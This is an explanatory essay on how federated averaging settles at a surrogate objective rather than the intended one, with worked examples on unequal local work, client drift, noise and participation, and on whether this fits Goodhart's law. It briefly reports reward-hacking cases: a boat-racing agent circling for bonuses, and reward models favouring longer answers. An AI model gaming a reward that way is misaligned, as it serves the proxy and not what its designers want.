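# When federated training minimises the wrong objective, and whether that is an instance of Goodhart's law

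## Federated averaging, proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its holders. These holders, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a central server, which combines the copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, or FedAvg. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. For a keyboard, the useful data include everything a person types, including passwords.

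Under common conditions, FedAvg is known to converge reliably to the minimum of an objective that nobody wrote down and that differs from the one its designers intended. Readers familiar with AI safety may think of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the intended goal once someone optimises it. Whether the law covers this case depends on how broadly one reads it and on what happens in a round of training.

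### One round of training

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that a loss falls. The loss is a score for how badly the model does on some set of data. Write F_i(x) for the average loss of model x on client i's data. With m clients, the designers set out to minimise a weighted sum of client losses:

F(x) = p_1 F_1(x) + p_2 F_2(x) + … + p_m F_m(x)

This is the intended objective, and x* is the model that minimises it. The weights p_i add up to one. In the original version, p_i is the client's share of all the examples, so a hospital with 900 of 1,000 records has a weight of 0.9. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, note that weights proportional to data give each example equal influence, while uniform weights give each client equal influence. A designer could want either, and the weights in F reflect that choice.

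One round of FedAvg then goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data by gradient descent. It works out which small change to the parameters would lower its own loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Each repetition is a local step.
3. Each client sends its trained model to the server and keeps its data.
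4. The server averages the models parameter by parameter, giving more weight to clients with more data. The average is the starting model for the next round.

A client that goes through its n_i examples E times in batches of B takes K_i = E × n_i / B local steps. In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests, 20 passes over 600 images in batches of 50 came to 240 steps. A client with 1,200 images would take 480. Clients with different amounts of data therefore take different numbers of steps by default, even if their devices are equally fast. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, add that if each round lasts a fixed time, faster devices take more steps, and that background processes or outages can change a device's count from one round to the next.

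Suppose every client participates and takes one gradient step using all of its data. Each client's new model is the old model minus a small move along that client's gradient. Averaging these models with the weights p_i gives the old model minus a small move along the gradient of F. This is ordinary gradient descent on the intended objective, as if all the data were in one place. From the second local step onwards, each client computes its gradient at a point that depends on its own data, so the average of those gradients is in general no longer the gradient of F at the model they all started from.

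Federated averaging takes many local steps per round, rather than one, because communication is the main constraint. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, from phones that would join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and then for only a few rounds a day. Computation on a modern phone with a small dataset was almost negligible by comparison. In their experiments, taking many local steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 relative to a method that communicates after every step.

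McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points and found that averaging their parameters produced a bad model. But when both networks started from the same point and trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Every FedAvg round also begins from a shared model, as in the second experiment. However, this result was an experimental finding about neural networks, and they warned that for general objectives the average could be arbitrarily bad.

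### Where training settles, and two meanings of "consistent"

A fixed point is a model that a full round of training leaves unchanged. Every client can still change its copy of the model during the round, as long as the changes cancel in the average.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the model is a single number x. Client A's loss is ½x², which is lowest at 0, and client B's is ½(x − 10)², which is lowest at 10. The clients have equal weights, so F is lowest at 5. Each step moves a client a tenth of the way to its own minimum. Starting from 5, one step takes A to 4.5 and B to 5.5, and their average is 5 again. So 5, which is x*, is a fixed point.

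If B now takes two steps while A still takes one, B moves from 5 to 5.95 and the average is 5.225. The model has moved away from the intended minimum, although F has not changed. Further rounds move it towards B until the two clients' updates cancel at about 6.55. We call this new fixed point x̃ to distinguish it from x*. The model converges to x̃ from any starting value, and each round closes about 14.5% of the remaining distance.

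Training in the toy case is consistent in the everyday sense. It is steady, ends in the same place every time, and levels off as a healthy run would. Federated-learning researchers use the word differently. For Wang and colleagues, an algorithm has objective consistency when its surrogate objective, the one whose minimum it actually approaches, equals the intended objective F. They write the surrogate as F̃ and derive a formula for it when clients do unequal amounts of work. Training in the toy case lacks objective consistency despite being consistent in the everyday sense, and this combination raises the question about Goodhart's law.

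Sun and Tao have since broadened the technical meaning. For them, consistency is a matter of degree. A client's local work is consistent with a step of the whole system insofar as it leaves intact what that step should achieve, whether that is a particular update, an objective or a constraint. Clients can disagree and still be consistent in this sense. At the minimum of F, their gradients can be large, as they were for A and B at 5, as long as they cancel out.

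Sun and Tao's analysis also distinguishes a wrong target from noise. In practice, clients compute gradients on random batches, so the averaged update varies randomly from round to round. In their bound, this noise is multiplied by the step size, so smaller steps reduce it. A systematic bias in the direction of the update is not multiplied by the step size. It can persist with smaller steps and larger batches, and training for more rounds does not remove it.

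### From a remark about money to a general law

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as an expert on monetary theory. The Bank asked him to find out how predictable the demand for money was, and the relationship he estimated in 1970 looked quite stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. If money demand responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could control lending through interest rates alone. It lifted the controls in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the relationship predicted, and it broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

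Goodhart thinks much of the explanation lay in the new regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates and so changed the behaviour behind the old statistics. Critics instead blamed lax policy. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries at the time. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the relationship for the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

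Goodhart made this observation in a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The law is usually worded to say that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart has said it feels slightly odd to owe his public reputation to a minor footnote.

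The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, which no longer mentions governments or economic statistics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, use the law more broadly still. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a forum where many of them write, applies it to any proxy for something valued, once that proxy comes under optimisation pressure. Its example is a Soviet story about a factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and switched to making large numbers of tiny ones.

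A proxy objective is something measurable that someone optimises in place of what they want. People use proxies because their preferences are usually too vague and complex to formalise, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) explain in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. For example, committees count citations because nobody can define a good scientist in numbers.

The original version of Goodhart's law involves people who react to a target, while the alignment version needs only a proxy and something that optimises it. Goodhart's banks changed their behaviour when the rules changed. He still treats the law this way in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, where a statistician fits a prediction model on clean data and people then manipulate their own details, at some cost, to get a better prediction. Plain FedAvg involves nobody who reacts to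 a target, so it is much more likely to count as an instance of the law under the alignment version than under the original.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This definition is precise enough to test cases against. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

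The regressional variant is the simplest. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average play less well than their height suggests, since some of them are tall without being skilled. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

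In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes into a region where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A rule that predicts damage from its readings will then fail in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by changing something that only correlates with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case from language models. Longer answers tend to be better, perhaps because informative answers are long. A reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, may therefore learn to score longer answers higher. If it does, selecting the answers with the highest scores makes them longer without making them better.

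The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. The standard example, which may not be true, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant were writing about regulators and metrics, so it is hard to say which of their variants FedAvg resembles, if any. FedAvg is also hard to fit to their definition, which requires a relationship that held before the optimisation and collapsed because of it. In the toy case, the minimum of F̃ was at about 6.55 from the first round, as soon as the clients' step counts and step size were set.

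Alignment researchers use the term "reward misspecification" for one common source of bad proxies, which is writing down a reward or loss that does not capture what the designers want. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives the well-known example of a simulated boat-racing agent that learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. The designers wanted the agent to win, but they rewarded it for collecting bonuses. TDWI argues that such cases are not implementation failures, because the agent did what it was rewarded for.

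With FedAvg, the designers can write F exactly as they mean it, including the weights, and still get a model that minimises something different, because local training and averaging don't carry out F exactly. This is arguably a failure of implementation. So if Goodhart's law applies to FedAvg, it applies even though nobody wrote down the wrong reward.

### Three views of the same gap

Papers on objective inconsistency and papers on Goodhart's law rarely cite each other. Federated-learning researchers treat the gap between F̃ and F as a problem in convergence analysis, while alignment researchers draw their examples mostly from rewards, metrics and people with incentives. Comparing the two requires reading primary papers from both fields and working through small cases by hand, as with clients A and B above.

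FedAvg can settle at the minimum of F̃ instead of the minimum of F. There are three views worth testing about what kind of failure this is.

- It is a proxy failure. F̃ has taken the place of F as the thing the training optimises, and optimising it well is what does the damage.
- It is a correctable error in the algorithm. Wang and colleagues divide each client's update by its number of local steps before averaging, a method they call FedNova, which removes the inconsistency due to unequal work. Nobody has a comparable repair for citation counts.
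- It is a reasonable price for less communication. Local steps save rounds, a displaced minimum is what they cost, and a designer who knows the cost may sensibly pay it. Sun and Tao lean this way when they ask how to weigh a correction against its communication cost.

These views differ on four points. One is whether anyone knows the intended objective. Proxies normally stand in for goals that nobody can write down, but F can be written in one line. That favours the view of FedAvg's gap as an error, unless F is itself a proxy for a vaguer goal, such as a model that serves people whose phones never took part in training.

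Another question is whether more training worsens performance on the intended objective, F. In overoptimisation, the failure that most worries alignment researchers, F deteriorates while the proxy is still improving. Formal accounts of Goodhart's law, including El-Mhamdi and Hoang's and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), classify cases by what happens to the goal as optimisation of the proxy continues. A model that keeps improving on F and then levels off short of the best value would be a milder case, closer to a trade-off.

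The views also differ on how much can be lost. We can't call a loss reasonable without some idea of how large it can be, and Wang and colleagues state that F̃ can differ arbitrarily from F.

Last, the cobra breeders knew about the reward and deliberately exploited the gap. In the toy case, client B pulled the shared model towards its own minimum by taking a second step, and it would have done so whether or not its owner knew that extra steps bring extra influence. An owner who did know could take more of them on purpose.

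## How federated averaging comes to minimise a different objective

In the toy case, client B gained influence over the shared model by taking a second local step. Unequal step counts are one of four known reasons why FedAvg settles away from x*. Another is client drift, which occurs even when all clients take the same number of steps. The other two are gradient noise and uneven participation, where some clients' updates reach the server more often than others'.

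Two of these gaps disappear as the step size goes to zero, and two remain. Some are equivalent to reweighting the client losses, but client drift in general is not. In some cases FedAvg has a fixed point but does not descend any function, so it minimises the wrong objective only in a loose sense.

Examples A and B below use invented numbers and hand arithmetic. The formulas behind them come from the papers named alongside.

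### Unequal local work

Suppose client i starts a round at the shared model x and takes K_i steps of size η. It moves by −η times the sum of the K_i gradients it computes on the way. If η is tiny, the client barely moves during the round, so each of those gradients is close to ∇F_i(x), the gradient at the starting point. Its whole movement is then close to −ηK_i∇F_i(x). The server averages these movements:

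change in x ≈ −η [p_1K_1∇F_1(x) + … + p_mK_m∇F_m(x)]

Gradient descent on F would need the coefficients p_i, and these are p_iK_i. Rescaling them to add up to one gives the weights that Wang and colleagues derived:

w_i = p_iK_i / (p_1K_1 + … + p_mK_m)

F̃(x) = w_1F_1(x) + … + w_mF_m(x)

The sum in the denominator only affects how far the model moves in a round. If all clients take the same number of steps, K cancels and w_i equals p_i.

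By default, FedAvg has each client make a fixed number of passes over its data, so K_i and p_i are both proportional to n_i, and w_i is proportional to n_i squared. If the hospital with 900 of the 1,000 records trains with one other hospital, which holds the remaining 100, the intended weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but the weights in F̃ are about 0.988 and 0.012. The smaller hospital loses almost nine tenths of its intended weight, even if nobody chose to reduce it.

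**Example A.** Two clients have equal weights and the losses ½x² and ½(x − 100)². The intended objective is lowest at x = 50. Client 1 takes one local step per round and client 2 takes three, so the weights in F̃ are ¼ and ¾, and F̃ is lowest at x = 75. Wang and colleagues prove that, for losses of this shape, FedAvg converges to this kind of weighted average of the clients' minima when the step size is small enough.

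They also give the exact fixed point at larger step sizes. Each step closes a fraction η of the distance to the client's own minimum, so K steps close a fraction 1 − (1 − η)^K. With a step size of 0.1, client 1 closes 10% of its distance in a round and client 2 closes 27.1%. Training stops moving where the two movements cancel:

0.1 × x̃ = 0.271 × (100 − x̃), which gives x̃ = 73.05

At a step size of 0.5 the fixed point is 63.6, and at 0.01 it is 74.8. Reducing the step size, the usual first remedy for problems with gradient descent, therefore takes the model further from 50 in this example. This happens because client 2's second and third steps are shorter than its first, since each step brings it closer to its minimum. When the steps are tiny, all three are almost the same length, so client 2 moves the model almost three times as far as it would in one step.

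The general theorem in the same paper covers losses with many local minima, such as those of neural networks. It assumes that gradients change smoothly, that batch gradients are correct on average with bounded noise, and that there is a limit on how much clients' gradients differ. Under these conditions FedAvg approaches a stationary point of F̃, where its gradient is zero. But the theorem uses a smaller step size when more rounds are planned, so it describes training in the limit of vanishing steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that clients with the same number of steps and the same local optimiser have no objective inconsistency. This is true in that limit but can fail at a fixed step size, as Example B will show.

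Counting steps is not enough when clients train with momentum, as many do. Each step then carries over part of the previous one, so a gradient computed early in the round keeps moving the model later on. Wang and colleagues therefore replace K_i with the sum of the coefficients that a client's gradients have in its final model. With a momentum factor of 0.9, one step still counts as 1, but three steps count as 2.71 + 1.9 + 1 = 5.61, which would move the minimum of F̃ in Example A from 75 to about 84.9. Clients with different step-size schedules can also get different weights, even if they take the same number of steps.

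Wang and colleagues seem to claim too much when they describe the remaining error in one simulation as another case of the non-vanishing gap. The simulation had 30 clients with quadratic losses, and every client drew a new step count each round from the same distribution. With these losses, each client has the same influence on average over the rounds, so the model's average position is x*. The remaining error looks more like noise around the right target than convergence to a wrong one. A lasting displacement requires some clients to do systematically more work than others.

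### Client drift with equal steps

Client drift occurs because a client's gradient changes as the client updates its local model. If one client's gradient shrinks faster than another's, the two clients will have different influence over a whole round, even if they take the same number of steps.

**Example B.** Client 1 again has the loss ½x². Client 2 has the loss 5(x − 100)², which has its minimum at x = 100. The curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as x changes, is 1 for client 1 and 10 for client 2. With equal weights, the intended minimum is at x = 1,000/11, or about 90.9. It is near 100 because client 2's loss rises much more steeply.

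Now both clients take ten local steps of size 0.05, starting from 90.9. Their gradients are equal and opposite there, so on the first step client 1 moves down by 4.55 and client 2 moves up by 4.55. If the server averaged at this point, the model would stay at 90.9. But client 2 has covered half the distance to its minimum, which halves its gradient. On the second step it moves up by only 2.27, while client 1 moves down by 4.32. After ten steps client 2 has almost reached its minimum of 100, at 99.99, while client 1 is at 54.4 and still moving down. The average is 77.2.

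Further rounds take the model down to the fixed point. Over ten steps client 1 closes 40.1% of its distance and client 2 closes 99.9%, so:

0.401 × x̃ = 0.999 × (100 − x̃), which gives x̃ = 71.3

The fixed point is 88.5 with two local steps, 81.1 with five, 50.1 with 100, and exactly 50 with unlimited steps. With unlimited steps, each client reaches its own minimum and the server averages the two minima. The result then no longer depends on how fast each client's loss rises away from its minimum, which is what put x* at 90.9.

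Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, found the exact surrogate for quadratic losses, the bowl-shaped kind in both examples. Write H_i for client i's curvature, which is a matrix if the model has several parameters, and I for the identity matrix. The surrogate depends on what they call a distortion matrix. For plain FedAvg it is:

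Q_i = I + (I − ηH_i) + (I − ηH_i)² + … + (I − ηH_i)^(K−1)

In the surrogate, each client's loss keeps its minimum, but its curvature changes from H_i to Q_iH_i. At any step size, a round of FedAvg is exactly one step of gradient descent on the weighted sum of these altered losses. If the step size is below one over the largest curvature, the surrogate has a single minimum. When clients use random batches, the equivalence holds for the average update.

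For a model with one parameter, Q_i is the number of steps at the starting gradient that would move client i as far as its K_i actual steps do. In Example B, both clients take ten steps, but Q_1 is 8.0 and Q_2 is 2.0. The surrogate therefore puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the original losses, although the intended weights are equal. The same calculation works when step counts differ. In Example A, client 1's single step gives Q_1 = 1 and client 2's three steps of size 0.1 give Q_2 = 2.71, which again leads to 73.05. As the step size goes to zero, the steps stop shrinking from one to the next, so Q_i approaches K_i and the weights return to p_iK_i.

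With several parameters, a client's steps can shrink quickly in one direction and slowly in another, and then no single weight per client describes the result. Suppose the model in Example B has a second parameter y, with the curvatures swapped. Client 1 has curvature 1 in x and 10 in y, client 2 has 10 in x and 1 in y, and their minima are at (0, 0) and (100, 100). With the same ten steps of size 0.05, FedAvg settles at (71.3, 28.7). A reweighting of the two original losses can put x at 71.3 only with weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, but those weights put y at 2.4. FedAvg still minimises a well-defined surrogate, but the surrogate's minimum does not minimise F_1 and F_2 under any weighting of the clients.

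#### How the drift depends on the step size

Most losses are not quadratic. For these, *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) derives the displacement to first order, the part that dominates when ηK is small. The analysis assumes that clients have equal weights and that their losses are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that each loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

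A short version of the argument, without their control of the error terms, goes as follows. After k steps, client i has moved by about −ηk∇F_i(x). Its gradient has changed accordingly, to about ∇F_i(x) − ηkH_i∇F_i(x). Adding up the gradients from k = 0 to k = K − 1 gives:

K∇F_i(x) − η × K(K − 1)/2 × H_i∇F_i(x)

The first term is what K steps would contribute if the gradient never changed, and the second is the drift. At a fixed point, the average of these sums over all clients must be zero. Near x*, the gradient of F is about H(x − x*), where H is the average curvature. Solving for the displacement gives:

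x̃ − x* ≈ η(K − 1)/2 × H⁻¹ × average of (H_i − H)∇F_i(x*)

The short argument gives a formula with H_i where the published one has H_i − H. The two formulas are equal because the clients' gradients cancel at x*, but the published form shows more clearly that only differences in curvature matter.

In Example B the average curvature is 5.5 and the clients' gradients at x* are 90.9 and −90.9. The part of the formula after η(K − 1)/2 comes to −74.4. With two steps of size 0.01, the predicted displacement is 0.005 × −74.4 = −0.37, and the exact one is −0.39. The formula is rougher with ten steps of size 0.05, where it predicts −16.7 and the exact value is −19.6. It would be useless for unlimited steps, since it grows with K forever while the true displacement levels off at −40.9. (An appendix to the paper prints the quadratic version with the opposite sign. Example B agrees with the sign used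 here.)

The formula gives zero displacement when K is 1, when every client's gradient is zero at x* (so the clients share a minimum), or when all clients have the same curvature at x*. Both curvatures in Example A are 1, so it would have settled at exactly 50 had both clients taken three steps. To first order, drift bias therefore requires clients to differ both in where their losses are minimised and in how sharply those losses curve. For quadratic losses, Mangold and colleagues prove this at any permitted step size, with a bound that multiplies the two differences together.

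This gap shrinks towards zero as the step size gets smaller, unlike the gap from unequal work. With ten local steps in Example B, it is 19.6 at a step size of 0.05, 1.8 at 0.005 and 0.17 at 0.0005. A designer could make the gap as small as they like by reducing the step size, but each round would then make less progress.

### When there is a fixed point but no objective

Both examples have an exact surrogate partly because they are so simple. In *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning*, Charles and Rush (2021) asked when FedAvg is gradient descent on some function. They studied a simplified version in which every client participates, takes K steps and computes exact gradients.

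Gradient descent moves the model downhill on some objective, but not every update rule does. For example, a rule that always pushes the model anticlockwise around a point would eventually bring it back to where it started, which is impossible if every step goes downhill. With two parameters x and y, a smooth rule is gradient descent on some objective only if a small change in y affects the update to x as much as a small change in x affects the update to y. In general, the matrix of these effects must be symmetric.

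A single gradient step always passes the symmetry test, because curvature matrices are symmetric. Several local steps involve a product of such matrices, one for each point the client visits, and the product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For quadratic losses the order doesn't matter, because the curvature is the same everywhere and the client multiplies the same matrix by itself, so FedAvg has a surrogate. It also has one when there is only one parameter, because the matrices are then ordinary numbers. This holds for losses of any shape with continuous gradients.

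Charles and Rush found a third case in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. They proved that a surrogate exists if each client's examples, treated as vectors, are at right angles to one another (mutually orthogonal). This condition is severe because a client cannot have more such examples than the model has parameters. They left open whether any other models in the family have a surrogate. Convexity does not guarantee one, as they show with the function e^x + e^(x+y), which is convex. The product of its curvature matrices at successive points of gradient descent depends on the order in which they are multiplied.

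They also constructed a case in which FedAvg can cycle instead of converging. It has two clients and two parameters, and each client's loss is a sum of two bowl-shaped functions cut off at a fixed height. The clients take many local steps, and the server moves only a small part of the way towards their average. From some starting points, the model then cycles periodically, even though nothing in the process is random. In that region FedAvg has no fixed point to reach and no function to descend, so it can't usefully be described as minimising the wrong objective there.

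However, a fixed point can exist without a surrogate. Mangold and colleagues prove that FedAvg converges to a single x̃ from any start if the losses are smooth and strongly convex, the gradients are exact, and the step size is at most 1/(2L), where L is the largest curvature. Their proof uses no surrogate and relies instead on the fact that if two copies of the same client start from different models, each local step brings them closer together. A full round therefore brings any two starting models closer, so repeated rounds lead to the same model.

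One can always invent a function that is lowest at x̃, such as the squared distance from x̃, which even falls in every round. But writing it down requires knowing where training will end, so it doesn't explain why training ends there. In the quadratic case, Charles and Konečný's surrogate can be written down before training starts, from the losses, the step size and the number of local steps.

For small steps the distinction matters less than it might seem. Some hand algebra on the drift expansion above shows that FedAvg with equal weights approximately follows the gradient of:

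F(x) − η(K − 1)/4 × average of ‖∇F_i(x)‖²

The second term is the average squared length of the clients' gradients, with a minus sign, so a model at which the clients' losses are steep scores better on this approximate surrogate than on F. In Example B, moving down from 90.9 makes client 2's loss much steeper, and FedAvg errs in that direction. The obstacles to an exact surrogate appear only in later terms, which shrink faster as the step size falls. So the claim that FedAvg descends a different objective is exact for quadratic losses and a good approximation for smooth losses with small steps, but it may be false with large steps and many parameters.

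### Gradient noise

So far the clients in the examples have used all their data at every step. With random batches and a constant step size, the model ends up in a cloud of positions, within which it keeps moving. Mangold and colleagues prove that, under much the same conditions as before, the distribution of these positions stabilises. They then ask where its centre lies.

If clients are identical and their loss is quadratic, the centre of the cloud is x*. The gradient of a quadratic loss changes at a constant rate, so the pulls towards the centre from either side balance exactly. If the loss is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, the pulls no longer balance around x* and the centre lies elsewhere, even if every client has the same loss and draws its batches from the same data.

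For a model with one parameter, the size of the shift in their formula reduces to:

η × |F‴| × σ² / (4mH²)

Here F‴ is the third derivative, the rate at which the curvature changes at x*, and σ² is the variance of one client's batch gradient. If F‴, σ² and H are all 1 and the step size is 0.1, the average of a single client's model is 0.025 away from x*. The model varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the shift would be hard to notice in any one run. With ten identical clients, the shift falls to 0.0025 and the standard deviation to about 0.07.

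Local training plays little part in this bias, because K does not appear in the leading term. Setting m to 1 gives the known bias of ordinary training on one machine with a constant step size, so it would be odd to call this bias specific to federated learning.

When clients differ and their losses are not quadratic, the total displacement is, to first order, the sum of the displacements from drift and noise. The noise term falls as the number of clients grows. The drift term does not, and it grows with K − 1, so it will usually dominate when there are many clients and many local steps. Experiments by Mangold and colleagues support treating the two as separate problems. They trained logistic regression on ten clients, once with identical but very noisy data and once with very different data and little noise. SCAFFOLD, a method designed to remove drift, corrected the bias when the clients'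 data differed but failed when the data were identical and noisy.

Whether noise changes the objective is partly a matter of wording. With one local step per round, the cloud is centred where the average gradient over it is zero. This centre is also a stationary point of a blurred version of F, in which the loss at each model is replaced by the average loss over a cloud of the same shape centred on that model. But the cloud's shape depends on the step size and the batches, so the blurred function is more a description of the noisy run than a goal given to training. Either way, the shift goes to zero as the step size does.

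### Uneven participation

The server's random choice of clients does no lasting harm if it is fair and every chosen client responds. Wang and colleagues note that the update only needs to have the right value on average. But the server cannot control which phones are charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and some phones meet those conditions far more often than others.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping*, studied uploads that fail at random. They had in mind clients such as cars that pass quickly between base stations. Write r_i for the probability that client i's update arrives in a given round. In their example, two clients have the same losses as in Example A, with minima at 0 and 100, and do equal amounts of work. Client 1's update arrives half the time. The server averages whatever arrives, and if nothing does, the model stays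 as it is. The expected model then tends to:

150 × r_2 / (1 + r_2)

If client 2's updates also arrive in half the rounds, this value is 50, as intended. It rises to about 71 if they arrive in 90% of rounds and falls to about 14 if they arrive in 10%.

When client 2 always gets through, both updates arrive in half of the rounds, and each gets a weight of ½. In the other half only client 2's update arrives, so it gets all the weight. Client 2's mean weight is therefore ¾, and the expected model tends to 75. Client 2 has three times the influence of client 1, although it participates only twice as often.

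The step size does not appear in the result because both clients close the same fraction of the distance to their minima in a round, so that fraction cancels. The formula describes an average over many possible runs, and a single run keeps moving around that average as different clients connect. Smaller steps would reduce this movement but would not change the average. Xiang and colleagues also consider connection probabilities that change over time and that the server does not know, which is closer to the conditions of a moving car or phone.

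How much influence a client gains depends on how the server handles missing updates. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a server that divides by the number of clients it selected, including those whose updates failed to arrive, so a missing update counts as no change. A client that reports alone then gets no extra weight, and influence is proportional to r_i. In the case above, where the probabilities are ½ and 1, the expected model would tend to 66.7 instead of 75.

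Weng and colleagues also combine uneven participation with unequal work. If the server selects clients in proportion to their intended weights and the steps are small, the weights in the surrogate are:

w_i = p_ir_iK_i / (p_1r_1K_1 + … + p_mr_mK_m)

The effects of unequal step counts and unequal participation multiply. If client 1 takes one step and its updates arrive half the time, while client 2 takes three steps and its updates always arrive, client 2 has six times the influence and the minimum moves to 85.7. The effects can also cancel. If client 2 took three steps but its updates arrived only a third as often as client 1's, the minimum would be back at 50. So a model that reaches the intended minimum doesn't prove that the clients did equal work or took part equally often. A client whose updates never arrive has no weight, whatever its p_i.

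Unequal work distorts the average within a single round, even if every update arrives. Weng and colleagues call this distortion structural. They call the distortion from uneven participation statistical, and it arises as lost updates shift the balance between clients over many rounds. They argue that existing corrections for one distortion generally leave the other in place.

The table below covers each cause on its own. "Small steps" means that η goes to zero while the number of local steps stays fixed.

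| Cause | What FedAvg approaches | Does the gap vanish with small steps? | Is it a plain reweighting of client losses? | Surrogate or only a fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal local work | Client losses with weights proportional to p_iK_i, for small steps | No | Yes, for small steps | Exact surrogate for quadratic losses; for other smooth losses, a surrogate in the small-step limit |
| Client drift | For quadratic losses, the same client minima with curvature Q_iH_i in place of H_i | Yes, roughly in proportion to η | Not in general, though it is for one-parameter quadratics | Exact surrogate for quadratics, one-parameter losses and some generalised linear models; for other smooth, strongly convex losses, a proven fixed point |
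| Gradient noise | A cloud of models whose centre is slightly off x* | Yes, roughly in proportion to η | No | A stable distribution of models, with a first-order formula for its centre |
| Uneven participation | Client losses with weights that depend on r_i and on how the server averages | No | Yes, on average over rounds, for small steps | Exact expected limit for the two-client example; for other smooth losses, a surrogate in the small-step limit |

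## The view that this is proxy failure

Wang and colleagues call F̃ a "mismatched" objective and warn that it can be "arbitrarily different" from the one the designers intended. An alignment researcher could say nearly the same about a badly chosen reward. On the proxy-failure view, the two problems are also alike in substance, because F̃ is closely related to the intended objective, FedAvg minimises it well, and a training run that has converged to the wrong minimum looks like a successful one.

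### F̃ as a proxy

In Example A, F is lowest at 50 and F̃ is lowest at 75. Between 0 and 100, a small change that lowers one also lowers the other, except from 50 to 75, where it raises the other. F̃ therefore tracks F more closely than most real-world metrics track the goals they stand for.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when maximising a proxy does harm. Some proxies leave out part of what matters. Others include everything but combine it wrongly, as when someone who values αx + βy doesn't know the weights and maximises x + y instead. When clients do unequal amounts of local work, FedAvg minimises a proxy of the second kind, with client losses in place of x and y. If a client's updates never arrive, its loss drops out of F̃, which becomes a proxy of the first kind.

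Neth's main results are about proxies that leave something out, and they don't carry over to FedAvg. In Neth's model, everything of value competes for limited resources, so maximising the proxy drives whatever it omits to its lowest possible level. Client losses don't compete in this way. If client 1 drops out of Example A, training settles at 100, where client 1's loss is 5,000. Moving to 110 would raise client 1's loss further, but it would also raise client 2's, so FedAvg neglects client 1 without making its loss as high as possible.

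El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, as an instance of Goodhart's law. The designers want low loss on new data, but they minimise the loss on the data they have because nothing else is available. If overfitting counts, Goodhart's law doesn't require anyone to have misunderstood the goal. This weakens the objection that the law is about badly chosen measures and nobody chose F̃. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people who minimise a training loss know that they are doing so, while someone running FedAvg may never have heard of F̃.

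Manheim and Garrabrant also describe overoptimisation loosely enough to support this view. They say it occurs when people use a metric so much that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Once FedAvg has reached x̃, further rounds are ineffective, even though F could still fall. Their informal description sets a much weaker condition than their formal definition, which requires a statistical relationship to collapse.

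At least one paper applies Goodhart's law to federated learning, but to a different problem. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models clients that manipulate the metrics on which their rewards depend, and considers what they do even when "the underlying optimization dynamics are well behaved". It therefore does not directly support the idea that the fixed point itself is a proxy failure.

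### Why a training run can look successful

The simplest sign that training has finished is that the model stops changing, but it also stops changing at x̃. Checking how closely the clients' updates agree doesn't help, because they can agree perfectly and all share the same bias, as Sun and Tao point out.

Evaluating the model on clients' data is more informative, but it may not be enough. Suppose the server in Example A evaluates the finished model with the intended weights. It gets a loss of 1,562.5, the correct value of F at 75, but that number doesn't show that a loss of 1,250 was available at 50. To find out, someone would have to train another model differently, for example with one local step per round, and compare the two.

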